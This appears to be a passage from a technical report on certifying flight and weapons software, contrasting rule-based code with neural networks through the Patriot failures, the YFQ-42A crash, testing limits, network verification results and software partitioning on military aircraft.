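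After 100 hours, the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second and, according to the Office, accumulated an error of 0.3433 seconds. That is about 0.000000095 seconds per count, the amount lost when one tenth is cut off after 23 binary places, leaving one bit for the sign. A Scud moving at 2,000 metres a second, the speed implied by the Office's figures, travels 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds.

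| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. At Dhahran the battery had been running for more than 100, so the shift was five times the limit. (Elsewhere the Office puts the Scud's speed at about Mach 5, or 3,750 miles an hour. That would make the shift about 575 metres, still far too much.)

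The designers had expected Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft, moving often to avoid detection and running for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in one place and kept running. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Its engineers corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but they did not calculate that, at the same rate, the old version would reach a 50% shift and stop tracking after 20 hours. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Crews could have reset the clock by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

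### Patriot shoots down friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British Tornado on 22 or 23 March (accounts differ) and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members in all. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile.

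US Central Command blamed the loss of the Tornado on a fault in its transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly. According to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*, the command's investigators also found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and believed it was defending itself. The Board found that the coalition's electronic friend-or-foe system performed very poorly in general, as training exercises had already shown, and that a Patriot battery received little information from other radars. It also criticised the largely automatic way crews operated Patriot. The Army had trained them to trust the software, which made sense for a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

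Even a rare error is dangerous when a system has many chances to make it. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the field had millions of occasions on which they could have observed a friendly aircraft, so even one misclassification per million would label a few of those aircraft as missiles. Patriot engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, which means 18% of its engagements were against its own side. Philip Coyle, a former director of weapons testing at the Pentagon, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that if the system could not tell a missile from an aeroplane, its crews needed much stricter rules for firing.

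The Board's public summary does not identify a coding error. The software may have applied its criteria exactly as engineers wrote them, but the criteria may have been a poor fit for that war. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributed the shoot-downs to "a complex mix of human and machine failures". The Board said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

### The YFQ-42A crash

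Both Patriot failures happened before DO-178C existed, and Patriot is not an aircraft. A more recent case involves flight software. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after takeoff from the company's airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company and the Air Force investigated jointly, and technical authorities approved a software change. Flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One (2026).

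David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft division, said the YFQ-42's autopilot was new. Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, quotes him as saying the standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours, mostly on slow aircraft that do not manoeuvre hard. The new one, built for sharp turns at high speed, had made about 43 flights.

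Trimble describes the new software as a "non-linear inversion autopilot". In this method, engineers write equations for how the aircraft responds to its controls, and the computer solves them in reverse to find the control movements that will produce a given manoeuvre. Those movements depend on the aircraft's weight and balance. If the computer's figure for the weight is 10% too high, it calls for 10% too much lift and the aircraft pulls up harder than intended. If the centre of gravity is further back than the computer's figure, the aircraft is less stable, and the same movement of the tail raises the nose further. General Atomics has not said which way its figures were wrong, or by how much.

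Neither the company nor the press has said whether the autopilot was rule-based or included a learned component. Inversion normally relies on equations that engineers write by hand, and Alexander's description of limits that have to be scaled with speed fits that approach. But researchers have also combined inversion with neural networks that correct for errors in the equations. The crash was therefore probably, but not certainly, a failure of rule-based software.

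It is also unclear at what stage the error arose. A programmer may have turned a correct formula into incorrect code, a mistake that tracing and testing are supposed to catch. The requirement may have contained the wrong formula. Or the formula and code may both have been right, and someone may have loaded the wrong figure for fuel or equipment.

### Finding and repairing a fault

Faults in rule-based software can kill people and destroy aircraft, so the objection that learned software makes mistakes applies to rule-based software too. Its defenders usually reply that engineers can find the faults, fix them and test the fixes.

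The Dhahran case supports much of this reply. The General Accounting Office's investigators traced the error to specific machine instructions and checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations. Once they understood the fault, they could predict the size of the shift for any running time. The Army released a corrected version only five days after receiving the Israeli data. Engineers could list every calculation that used the converted time, then retest those and whatever depended on them.

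A neural network that mistook a Tornado for a missile would be harder to repair. If the battery had recorded its radar data, developers could reproduce the mistake exactly, and they could retrain the network with more examples of Tornados. But they would struggle to tell which other aircraft the network might misclassify for the same reason, because there would be no single faulty instruction to find. Retraining can change every parameter, so they would also have to repeat all the tests, and a better average score might hide a new mistake about another aircraft.

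| Step | Rule-based software | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | Possible with recorded inputs and internal state | Possible with recorded inputs, if the model is frozen |
| Find the cause | Trace the wrong output back to a line of code or a requirement | Look for gaps or errors in the training data, often without certainty |
| Correct it | Change the line or the requirement | Change the data or the training, then retrain |
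| Check the correction | Retest the changed part and everything that depends on it | Retest everything |

Rule-based software has the greatest advantage when the fault lies in a single calculation. When many rules, sensors and people interact, as in 2003, investigators may never find one cause to correct. The Board recommended repairs to the friend-or-foe system, better links between air-defence systems, and changes to Patriot's software, displays and training. Investigators also need records. In 1991 Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach external ones because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. The Israelis used recorders, and the Army learned of the clock error from their data.

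A correction also needs evidence that it works. Even if the YFQ-42A's revised autopilot flew 43 times without a loss, the true loss rate could still be nearly 7% per flight at 95% confidence. For now, the evidence for the new software has to come mainly from analysis and ground testing. A correction also can't help until it reaches the field. At Dhahran, 28 people died while the Army's fix for a fault it had already found was in transit.

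### When the requirement is wrong

Conventional software can also fail because of faults that begin before anyone writes code. Under DO-178C, developers must show that the software does what its requirements call for. If a requirement is wrong, programmers can implement it correctly, testers can confirm this, and coverage can reach 100% while the fault remains.

Patriot's clock error shows how easily software can meet a requirement and still fail. If the Army had required the system to track a Scud after eight hours of continuous running, longer than the designers expected it to stay in one place, the old software would have passed, because a 20% shift in the range gate still left the target inside it. Only a requirement to run for a day or more would have exposed the error, and nobody had thought to write one. The Army ran an endurance test after the war.

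Other defence systems besides Patriot had wrong requirements. The General Accounting Office's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, from the early 1990s, called defining requirements a recurring problem in defence software. It also found programmes that tested against inaccurate models or left out tests of the whole system. Either shortcut removes a chance to discover that a requirement does not match real conditions.

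A much deadlier failure came later in civil aviation, when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The design allowed the software to act on a false reading from a single sensor. Under one of the European military criteria, designers should avoid relying on a single source for safety-critical data. But they can apply that criterion only if someone recognizes that the data are safety-critical, and Boeing had underestimated the danger.

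Engineers look for wrong requirements through hazard analysis, realistic trials and user reports. None of these methods gives a result as definite as a coverage figure. Learned components have the same problem, because their developers can misjudge the conditions of use when they choose the training data. If the Army had trained a classifier for a war full of incoming missiles, the classifier could also have been badly prepared for 41,000 friendly flights.

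## Why can a trained model not supply the same proof?

Learned components usually provide less evidence than airworthiness officials expect from flight software. The US Air Force said so in an October 2022 advisory, AA-22-02, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality*, which applies to every aircraft the service owns, leases or operates.

The officials use the term "complex functions" for software that gets its behaviour from training, such as a neural network. They warned that ordinary testing and analysis may not fully verify such software, so it typically fails some of the expectations in Section 15 of MIL-HDBK-516C, the military criteria for computers and software. A programme that wants to use it in a safety-critical function may need a special architecture, tailored criteria and its own methods of showing compliance. The officials did not forbid such use,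 and they asked programmes to consult Air Force engineers early. But they did not specify what the tailored criteria should contain, and the Air Force does not appear to have published a successor that does.

One reason they gave was that complex functions can be nondeterministic. Britain's Military Aviation Authority goes further in its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), calling the technology "inherently non-deterministic". But a frozen model, which no longer changes after training, can be deterministic, and making it so would remove very little of the difficulty. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give a better explanation in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which would all like to sell aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. They accept that a trained model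 responds consistently to similar inputs, and trace the problem to requirements, coverage and behaviour on unfamiliar data.

### "Recognise a tank"

Engineers could break the requirement for a landing-gear horn into statements precise enough to code and test, but it is hard to do the same with "recognise a tank". If they defined a tank as a vehicle with tracks, a turret and a long gun, the definition would also cover self-propelled howitzers and burnt-out tanks that can no longer fight. A tank under netting behind a wall may show none of these features.

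Engineers can write a testable requirement for the whole function, for example that it must find 95% of tanks at two kilometres in daylight. A tester can check that figure on a sample of pictures. But nobody can work out from the requirement what any single parameter in the network should be, so engineers cannot trace it through lower-level requirements to the code.

To train a model to detect tanks, developers collect thousands of pictures and people label the tanks in them. These labeled pictures take the place of the detailed requirements used in conventional software. If none of them shows snow, the model may learn to ignore tanks in snow, even though nobody decided that it could. A reviewer can see that snow is missing from a written list of weather conditions, but with 50,000 pictures she has to think of snow before she can look for it.

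EASA, the European Union's civil aviation safety agency, wants developers to address this by writing requirements for the data. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that its guidance requires developers to check that the data are complete and correctly labelled, and to be able to trace each version of a model back to the data and training run that produced it. This helps investigators look for gaps in the pictures after an accident. But it does not give a reason for any one parameter, so developers cannot apply DO-178C's rule about untraced lines of code to a weight of 2.1.

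In reinforcement learning, developers express the requirement even less directly, because they supply only a score and no labels. If the score for an air-combat agent rewarded only getting behind the opponent, training would not teach the agent to avoid flying into a hill unless the simulator ended the fight there.

### Two tests, full coverage

Testers use structural coverage to find code that their tests have not exercised. The toy network from the start of the report, which scores radar tracks for threat, shows why this method fails for a neural network.

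The network contains only two decisions, one in each intermediate unit. Each unit computes a weighted sum and applies an operation called ReLU, which a program can carry out as "if the sum is above zero, keep it, otherwise use zero". A missile at 600 knots makes the first unit's sum positive and the second's negative, and a slow helicopter does the reverse. Testing the network on these two inputs therefore runs every line and takes every branch. Because each decision has only one condition, the two tests satisfy even modified condition/decision coverage.

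Suppose training had gone wrong and given both altitude weights the opposite sign, 1.4 instead of −1.4 and −0.8 instead of 0.8.

| Track | Correct network | Network with reversed altitude weights |
|---|---|---|
| Missile: 600 knots, 100 feet, passing within 500 yards | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Helicopter: 50 knots, 100 feet, passing within 1,000 yards | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Airliner: 480 knots, 35,000 feet, passing directly overhead | Under 0.01 | 1.00 |

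The two tests give almost the same scores for both networks, and coverage is 100% for both. The faulty network also assigns a near-100% probability that an airliner is a threat. If an engineer had written a rule that tracks above 10,000 feet are harmless, neither test would have run the code that clears a high track, and the coverage tool would have reported that. The network has no separate line of code for high altitude, so the tool has nothing to report.

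In many programs the ReLU is a single instruction with no branch, so testers don't need a second input to cover another branch. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that one test case can give 100% coverage because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

A competent tester would think to try an airliner when a network has three inputs that a person understands, but such cases are much harder to think of when the inputs are 150,000 pixel values. Coverage was supposed to help with the cases that the tester had not thought of.

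### Three billion hours without a failure

Testers could ignore how the software works inside and run it for long enough to measure its reliability. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, calculates how long that would take. The paper is about software in general.

Suppose software fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. Under their model, the probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λn). If testers see no failures in *n* hours, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely:

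```
e^(−λn) = 0.05
     λn = 3.0
      λ = 3/n
```

After 3,000 hours without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 hours. Demonstrating a lower rate takes proportionately more testing.

| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft flying nonstop | Time for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
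| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

The last row is the usual civil target for a catastrophic failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this target is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each with one system that just met it, would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 30 years. Every airliner also has many critical systems.

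Littlewood and Strigini add that armed forces often accept lower safety targets than civil operators. A sophisticated design may be more likely to survive an enemy attack, even though a simple, conservative one is less likely to fail on its own. Published targets for military software are hard to find, and the US safety standard sets none, because it grades software by its degree of control instead of its probability of failure. A programme that accepted one failure in a million hours would still need the three million hours in the middle row.

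Finding and removing faults does not shorten the wait much. Butler and Finelli looked at an experiment in which a program's chance of failing on a given input dropped from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 faults to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

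Simulation accumulates hours faster than flying, but the same arithmetic applies. Helsing's Centaur agent trained for more than 500,000 simulated flight hours, but those hours do not support any failure rate because the agent kept changing during them. The same number of test hours on a frozen model, with no failures, would support a rate of at most six failures per million hours, and only to the extent that the simulator resembled real flight.

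The limits of testing apply to hand-written software as well as to machine learning. General Atomics reports 9.3 million hours for its standard autopilot. Even with no failures and no changes in that time, those hours could not prove a failure rate below about one in three million hours. No developer has shown by testing that a hand-written flight control program meets the civil target, and none has to, because the target excludes software faults. Regulators instead accept evidence of how developers wrote and checked the program. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this was enough. They thought that combining test results with other evidence raises the reliability that developers can demonstrate, but not as far as the most critical systems need.

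Conventional software lacks the number too, but regulators have decades of experience with the evidence used in its place. The developer of a trained network cannot offer most of that evidence, and testing cannot make up for what is missing.

### When the pictures change

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and they knew of no method for testing software in one environment and predicting how it would perform in another. For learned components, this problem takes the form of distribution shift.

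*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a network of about 1.8 million parameters that Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara trained to recognise road signs in German photographs. They then tested it on photographs from Belgium and China, keeping only the types of sign that also appear in the German set.

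| Test photographs | Types of sign | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 43 | 96.45% | 36 |
| Belgian | 23 | 88.17% | 118 |
| Chinese | 15 | 81.50% | 185 |

The error rate rose fivefold between Germany and China, although every sign belonged to a type the network had learned. The comparison is imperfect because the three sets contain different mixtures of signs. Still, anyone relying on the German figure would have badly overestimated how well the network would do in China. Road signs are also among the easiest objects to recognise, since governments design them to be conspicuous.

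A military example is older and less well documented. In December 2021 Defense One reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, about an experimental target-recognition program. The program was trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. It was then given data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, and was right only about 25% of the time while reporting about 90% confidence. These figures come from one official's spoken remarks about a program that is now obsolete, and newer models may cope better with a change of angle. But a network calculates its confidence with the same parameters that produce its answer, so an unfamiliar image can make both wrong at once, and an operator who sees "90%" has no warning of the error.

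An enemy can also cause a shift deliberately. An attacker with a copy of a network can calculate how its output responds to each pixel and nudge thousands of pixels slightly in whichever direction does most harm. Eraşcu and Postovan tested three road-sign networks against this threat, using three photographs for each. They asked whether an attacker could make the network misread the sign by changing each pixel by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the most successful tool found a working attack in 36 of the 45 cases. No tool could prove the network safe in any of the other nine.

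The sample is only nine photographs, and most of the parameters in these networks can take only two values, which is unusual. An enemy normally can't edit the pixels in someone else's camera and has to change the scene with paint, netting or decoys, which is harder to do precisely. The result shows that small changes can defeat a network that scores well on ordinary tests, but not how often an enemy would succeed.

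Enemies can also fool rule-based software. A pilot who learned that a ship's automatic rule applied only above 500 knots could approach at 490. The ship's officers also know about that gap, because the speed is written in the rule, and they can decide whether to accept it. But neither side knows where a neural network's gaps are until someone searches for them, and the enemy may search more thoroughly than the navy does.

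### What a network verifier proves

Each test checks one input. A network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a region, and it is the most promising way to replace the missing evidence.

Suppose the Navy wanted to be sure that the toy network gives a score of at least 0.5 to any track at 340 to 700 knots, no higher than 200 feet, that will pass within 3,000 yards of the ship. That region contains infinitely many tracks, so testers could never try them all. A simple verifier would proceed like this:

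1. It finds the lowest value that the first unit can take anywhere in the region. This is 0.486, for a track at 340 knots and 200 feet that passes directly overhead.
2. It finds the highest value of the second unit, which lowers the score. This is 0.320, at the same speed and height but passing 3,000 yards away.
3. It combines the two and concludes that the score cannot fall below 0.48. That is not good enough, because the Navy wants 0.5.
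4. No real track can pass both directly overhead and 3,000 yards away, so the estimate in step 3 was too pessimistic. The verifier splits the region at 1,500 yards and repeats the calculation for each half. The lowest possible scores are now 0.64 for the near half and 0.52 for the far half, which proves the statement for every track.

If one of the halves had failed, the verifier would have split it again, and it might eventually have found a real track that scored below 0.5. That counterexample would have given developers a specific fault to work on. But the number of pieces can double with every round of splitting, so a large network can take impractically long to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that the strongest tools still work by bounding and splitting, but they use much tighter bounds than those in this example and do the arithmetic on graphics processors.

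For years, researchers have tested verifiers on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The original design looks up its advice in a very large table. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network receives five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score: carry on, or turn left or right, gently or sharply.

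These networks suit verification because an engineer can state the rules in terms of the five numbers. For example, the network must never advise carrying on if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards this one. Four of the ten rules apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. When researchers first tried to run them, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools completed all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds for each check. They proved that the network obeyed the rule in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

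The competition also covered much larger networks. The results below come from the best tool in each row.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Statements to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 each | Rules about whole classes of encounter | 139 proven, 47 refuted |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays within limits, or moves in the right direction, as sensor readings change | 45 proven, 17 refuted |
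| Recognising indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label survives a tiny movement of the camera | 93 proven, 6 refuted, 1 open |
| Recognising road signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 0 proven, 36 refuted, 9 open |
| Sorting photographs of everyday things (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 | 18 proven |

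The statements to be proved get weaker as the networks get bigger. The ACAS Xu rules define good advice, while the statements about VGG-16, the largest network, cover only what happens when particular photographs are altered slightly. So size may still matter, even though the tools proved every statement about VGG-16 and none about the road-sign networks. The movements in the camera test are also tiny, on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

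Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small photographs in ten categories, on which ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy. One network trained for provability classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and a verifier could guarantee the correct answer for 66.0% of them against pixel changes of up to 2 units out of 255. When developers trained the same design to withstand changes of 8 units, accuracy fell to 57.2% and the guaranteed share to 35.5%.

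Verifiers are also software, and they have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a fault without a valid counterexample. The overall winner made one such error, and a tool that came fourth made 94. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold when the network runs. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that another program can check. Until then, an airworthiness official would be wise to ask for the same answer from at least two tools.

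### A proof about pixels is not a proof about tanks

Suppose a verifier proves that a network will keep labelling one photograph "tank" as long as no pixel changes by more than a small limit. The proof covers a vast number of images, but they are all nearly identical to the original. If the tank turns 30 degrees or the sun goes behind a cloud, most of the pixels change by far more than the limit and the proof no longer applies. The proof also doesn't show that the label is right, because a verifier could prove just as rigorously that a network will keep labelling a photograph of a school bus "tank".

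To prove that a network recognises tanks, someone would have to give the verifier a mathematical description of every image that contains a tank. That description would be the requirement, and engineers use a network largely because they could not write it.

Researchers can partly get around this by having a second network draw the pictures. In one part of the competition, a generator network receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier has only five inputs to consider when it tries to prove that a recognition network reads the distance correctly from every image the generator can draw within a given range. In 2026 the best tools proved 8 of these 21 statements and refuted 12. Such a proof is more meaningful because it concerns vehicles and distances. However, it holds only for the generator's images,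 and nobody can prove that those resemble the real world closely enough. Developers would have to test the resemblance, with the limits on testing described above.

### Civil standards are still in draft

Civil aviation has no finished standard for learned components either. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, by a joint committee of the American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, analyses why developers cannot reliably use the existing standards for these components. The committee is now drafting a new standard, ARP6983, which will appear in Europe as ED-324.

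Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the intended approach, in which developers first follow a new process for collecting data, training the model and verifying it. They then install the model under the usual rules for aircraft software and hardware, including DO-178C. They must also show that the installed model performs like the trained one, because moving it from a powerful training computer to a small aircraft processor can subtly change its outputs.

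In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft. The target has since slipped to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. The first edition will apply only to software at DO-178C's levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for the more critical levels, A and B. A separate study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The first edition will therefore not cover an agent like Centaur if its failure could bring down the aircraft, both because the agent uses reinforcement learning and because its software would be too critical.

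EASA and its American counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), have taken different approaches. EASA wants general rules first. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and had not yet answered the comments by September 2026. In the meantime, it can set special conditions for particular projects, such as EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, which applies to small aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's position that it will at first accept learned components only if they contain nothing at level A or B and their developers trained them on labelled examples before installation. A June 2026 concept paper has since extended EASA's work to reinforcement learning and advanced automation, but this is guidance and not yet law.

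The FAA prefers to approve individual projects and write general rules later. It also thinks the new standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. It would rather have developers measure properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the inputs it will receive. This approach is sensible for a minor function, where a few thousand hours of testing may be enough. For a function that must not fail in a billion hours, no measurement of the finished product can prove that it meets that requirement, so regulators have to rely on the development process, and they do not yet trust the process for learned components.

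Military authorities can set their own rules, but they have not got further. The MAA acknowledged in February 2024 that suitable standards did not exist and promised to develop them with industry. Until then, British developers must apply the existing principles. If a learned component could affect the aircraft's engines, flight path or flight controls, they must show that it is reliable and robust and that it fails safely. Where they cannot comply because no standard fits, they may argue their case with evidence from rigorous trials and testing, although such evidence is weakest for rare failures.

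Military use also raises problems that a civil standard will not solve. An airline flies known routes and can collect data on them all, whereas an air force may have few pictures of an enemy's newest vehicle and none taken in the place where the next war starts. Its opponents will study its systems and try to defeat them. It may also want to retrain a model within days of encountering something new, and every retrained version needs testing again.

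### The case for small frozen networks

Some engineers think certification need not be this hard, because a small frozen network with a narrow task can pass under existing rules. Their example is a function that Collins Aerospace developed to recommend a cruising altitude to airline pilots. A conventional algorithm could already do this but needed a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network.

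According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then agreed in writing on how Collins could show that the function meets the airworthiness rules. It did not accept a lower level of assurance on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger program. Cofer works for Collins, so this is the company's own account of its success. The agreement also covers only what evidence the FAA will accept and does not certify a product. Still, it sets a precedent and shows that regulators can deal with neural networks in at least some cases.

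Collins deliberately picked an easy case. The function is at level D, the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and a poor recommendation only wastes fuel. More importantly, the old algorithm serves as the missing requirement. Developers can run it on any combination of inputs and compare its answer with the network's. ACAS Xu has the same advantage because its networks imitate a table. With such a reference and only a handful of physically meaningful inputs, developers can generate as many test cases as they like and use a verifier to look for errors at inputs between those cases. There is a good argument that such networks could eventually be used above level D, particularly if a simple monitor can overrule them.

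A network is easiest to certify when engineers already have an algorithm that does the same job, but then its only benefit is saving memory or computing time. Armed forces mostly want learned components for tasks such as recognising vehicles or choosing tactics, where nobody has managed to write a good algorithm, so engineers have no reference to check the network against.

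## How are the two kinds of software kept apart in one machine?

A tactics model can run on an aircraft without the evidence that flight control software needs, if engineers can show that it cannot disturb that software. They usually do this by partitioning the computer, which means giving each program its own memory, a guaranteed share of processor time and fixed channels for messages. Under DO-178C, each partitioned program needs to meet only the level that its own failures require, while programs that share a computer without this protection must all meet the level of the most critical one.

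### Memory, time and messages

ARINC 653, an avionics standard from the 1990s, describes how an operating system should partition a computer. Engineers write a timetable before the flight, and the operating system repeats it without change. If the flight control program runs 80 times a second, a simplified timetable could look like this:

| Milliseconds in each cycle | Program |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Flight control |
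| 5 to 6.5 | Weapon control |
| 6.5 to 11.5 | Tactics model |
| 11.5 to 12.5 | Spare |

If a bug traps the tactics model in an endless loop, a hardware timer interrupts it at 11.5 milliseconds and the operating system takes back the processor, so flight control starts its next cycle on time. Without the timetable, the loop might delay flight control for half a second, which is 40 cycles and long enough to lose an unstable aircraft. The timetable also slows the tactics model. A model that needs 20 milliseconds of computing for each decision has to spread the work over four cycles, so it can make only 20 decisions a second.

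A circuit called the memory management unit checks every memory address that a program tries to use. If the tactics model tries to write outside its own area, the circuit blocks the attempt and alerts the operating system, which can restart the model or shut it down while the other programs keep running.

Programs exchange data only through ports that engineers connect in advance. A sampling port holds only the latest message and marks it as invalid once it is too old. A queuing port stores messages in order, up to a fixed number, so a program that sends 10,000 commands in a second fills one queue and does no damage elsewhere. If engineers give the tactics model no port to weapon control, it cannot send a launch command, however badly it malfunctions.

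Partitioning depends on the operating system and its timetable, so developers must supply the same evidence for both as for the most critical program. It is weaker on multicore processors because their cores share memory.

An air force can avoid some of this sharing by adding a second computer. A diagram from the U.S. Air Force (2024) shows a "sidecar" computer for older aircraft, which holds new mission functions and sits beside the existing mission computer and the flight-critical processing. For the F-35 fighter, the service is instead considering setting aside part of the aircraft's existing central processor for new mission software. Liu and Noble (2026), who lead the Air Force group that maintains its mission-system architectures, describe these early plans in *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board*.

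### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

The Air Force separates the two kinds of software in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that it plans to fly alongside crewed fighters. Both the YFQ-42A, made by General Atomics, and the YFQ-44A, made by Anduril, run flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely and carries out basic manoeuvres, and mission autonomy, which decides what the aircraft should do to accomplish a task.

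In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who is in charge of buying the Air Force's fighters, described flight autonomy as "the basic things that make sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe". Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is working out how to use the wingmen, called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat". The division applies even to take-off, when an operator gives the order, mission autonomy passes it on, and flight autonomy gets the aircraft off the ground.

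Two government-owned sets of rules, called reference architectures, define how the parts connect. The Air Force announced their public release on 28 July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) standardises the messages between mission autonomy and the rest of the aircraft, so that a supplier can write one program for several types of aircraft. The Agile Mission Suite architecture covers sensors, electronic warfare equipment and similar systems. Open Arsenal's official page, *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)*, compares the result to an app store.

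Officials have made different promises about how software updates affect airworthiness. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, both architectures allow updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". Six weeks earlier, Liu and Noble had promised no impact for the mission suite but only "reduced" impact for autonomy. Their version is more plausible because new radio software does not move the aircraft, whereas new mission autonomy may command turns and climbs that the old version never did, and someone has to check that the flight software can handle them.

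### From a learned tactic to a control surface

The following steps use invented numbers to show how a typical design would carry out one command. The Air Force has not published the full sequence for either wingman.

1. A learned tactics model decides that the aircraft should turn hard to the right. Ordinary code puts the decision into a standard message: turn to heading 090 at 7 g, meaning that the wings must lift seven times the aircraft's weight.
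2. The interface checks the message itself. It rejects a message that is damaged, incomplete or older than a tenth of a second, or that contains an impossible value such as a heading of 400 degrees.
3. The flight autonomy checks authority. It ignores the command if the operator has not put this mission program in control, or if the aircraft is still taking off.
4. The flight autonomy projects the path forward and compares it with a minimum altitude and with geozones, which are areas that the aircraft must stay inside or keep out of. Managing geozones is one of the A-GRA capabilities that Liu and Noble planned to test in flight.
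5. The flight autonomy checks whether the aircraft can physically make the turn. Lift rises with the square of speed, so an aircraft that stalls at 130 knots in level flight can pull at most (300/130)², or 5.3 g, at 300 knots. The software keeps a 10% margin and cuts the request from 7 g to 4.8 g.
6. The control laws calculate how far to move each surface. Several computers do the same calculation, and the aircraft disregards one that disagrees with the others.
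7. Electronics at each actuator, the motor or hydraulic device that moves a surface, confirm that the surface has reached the commanded position.

The learned component takes part only in the first step. If it crashes or sends garbage, rule-based software downstream can discard its output and put the aircraft into a holding pattern.

### Changing the mission program in mid-flight

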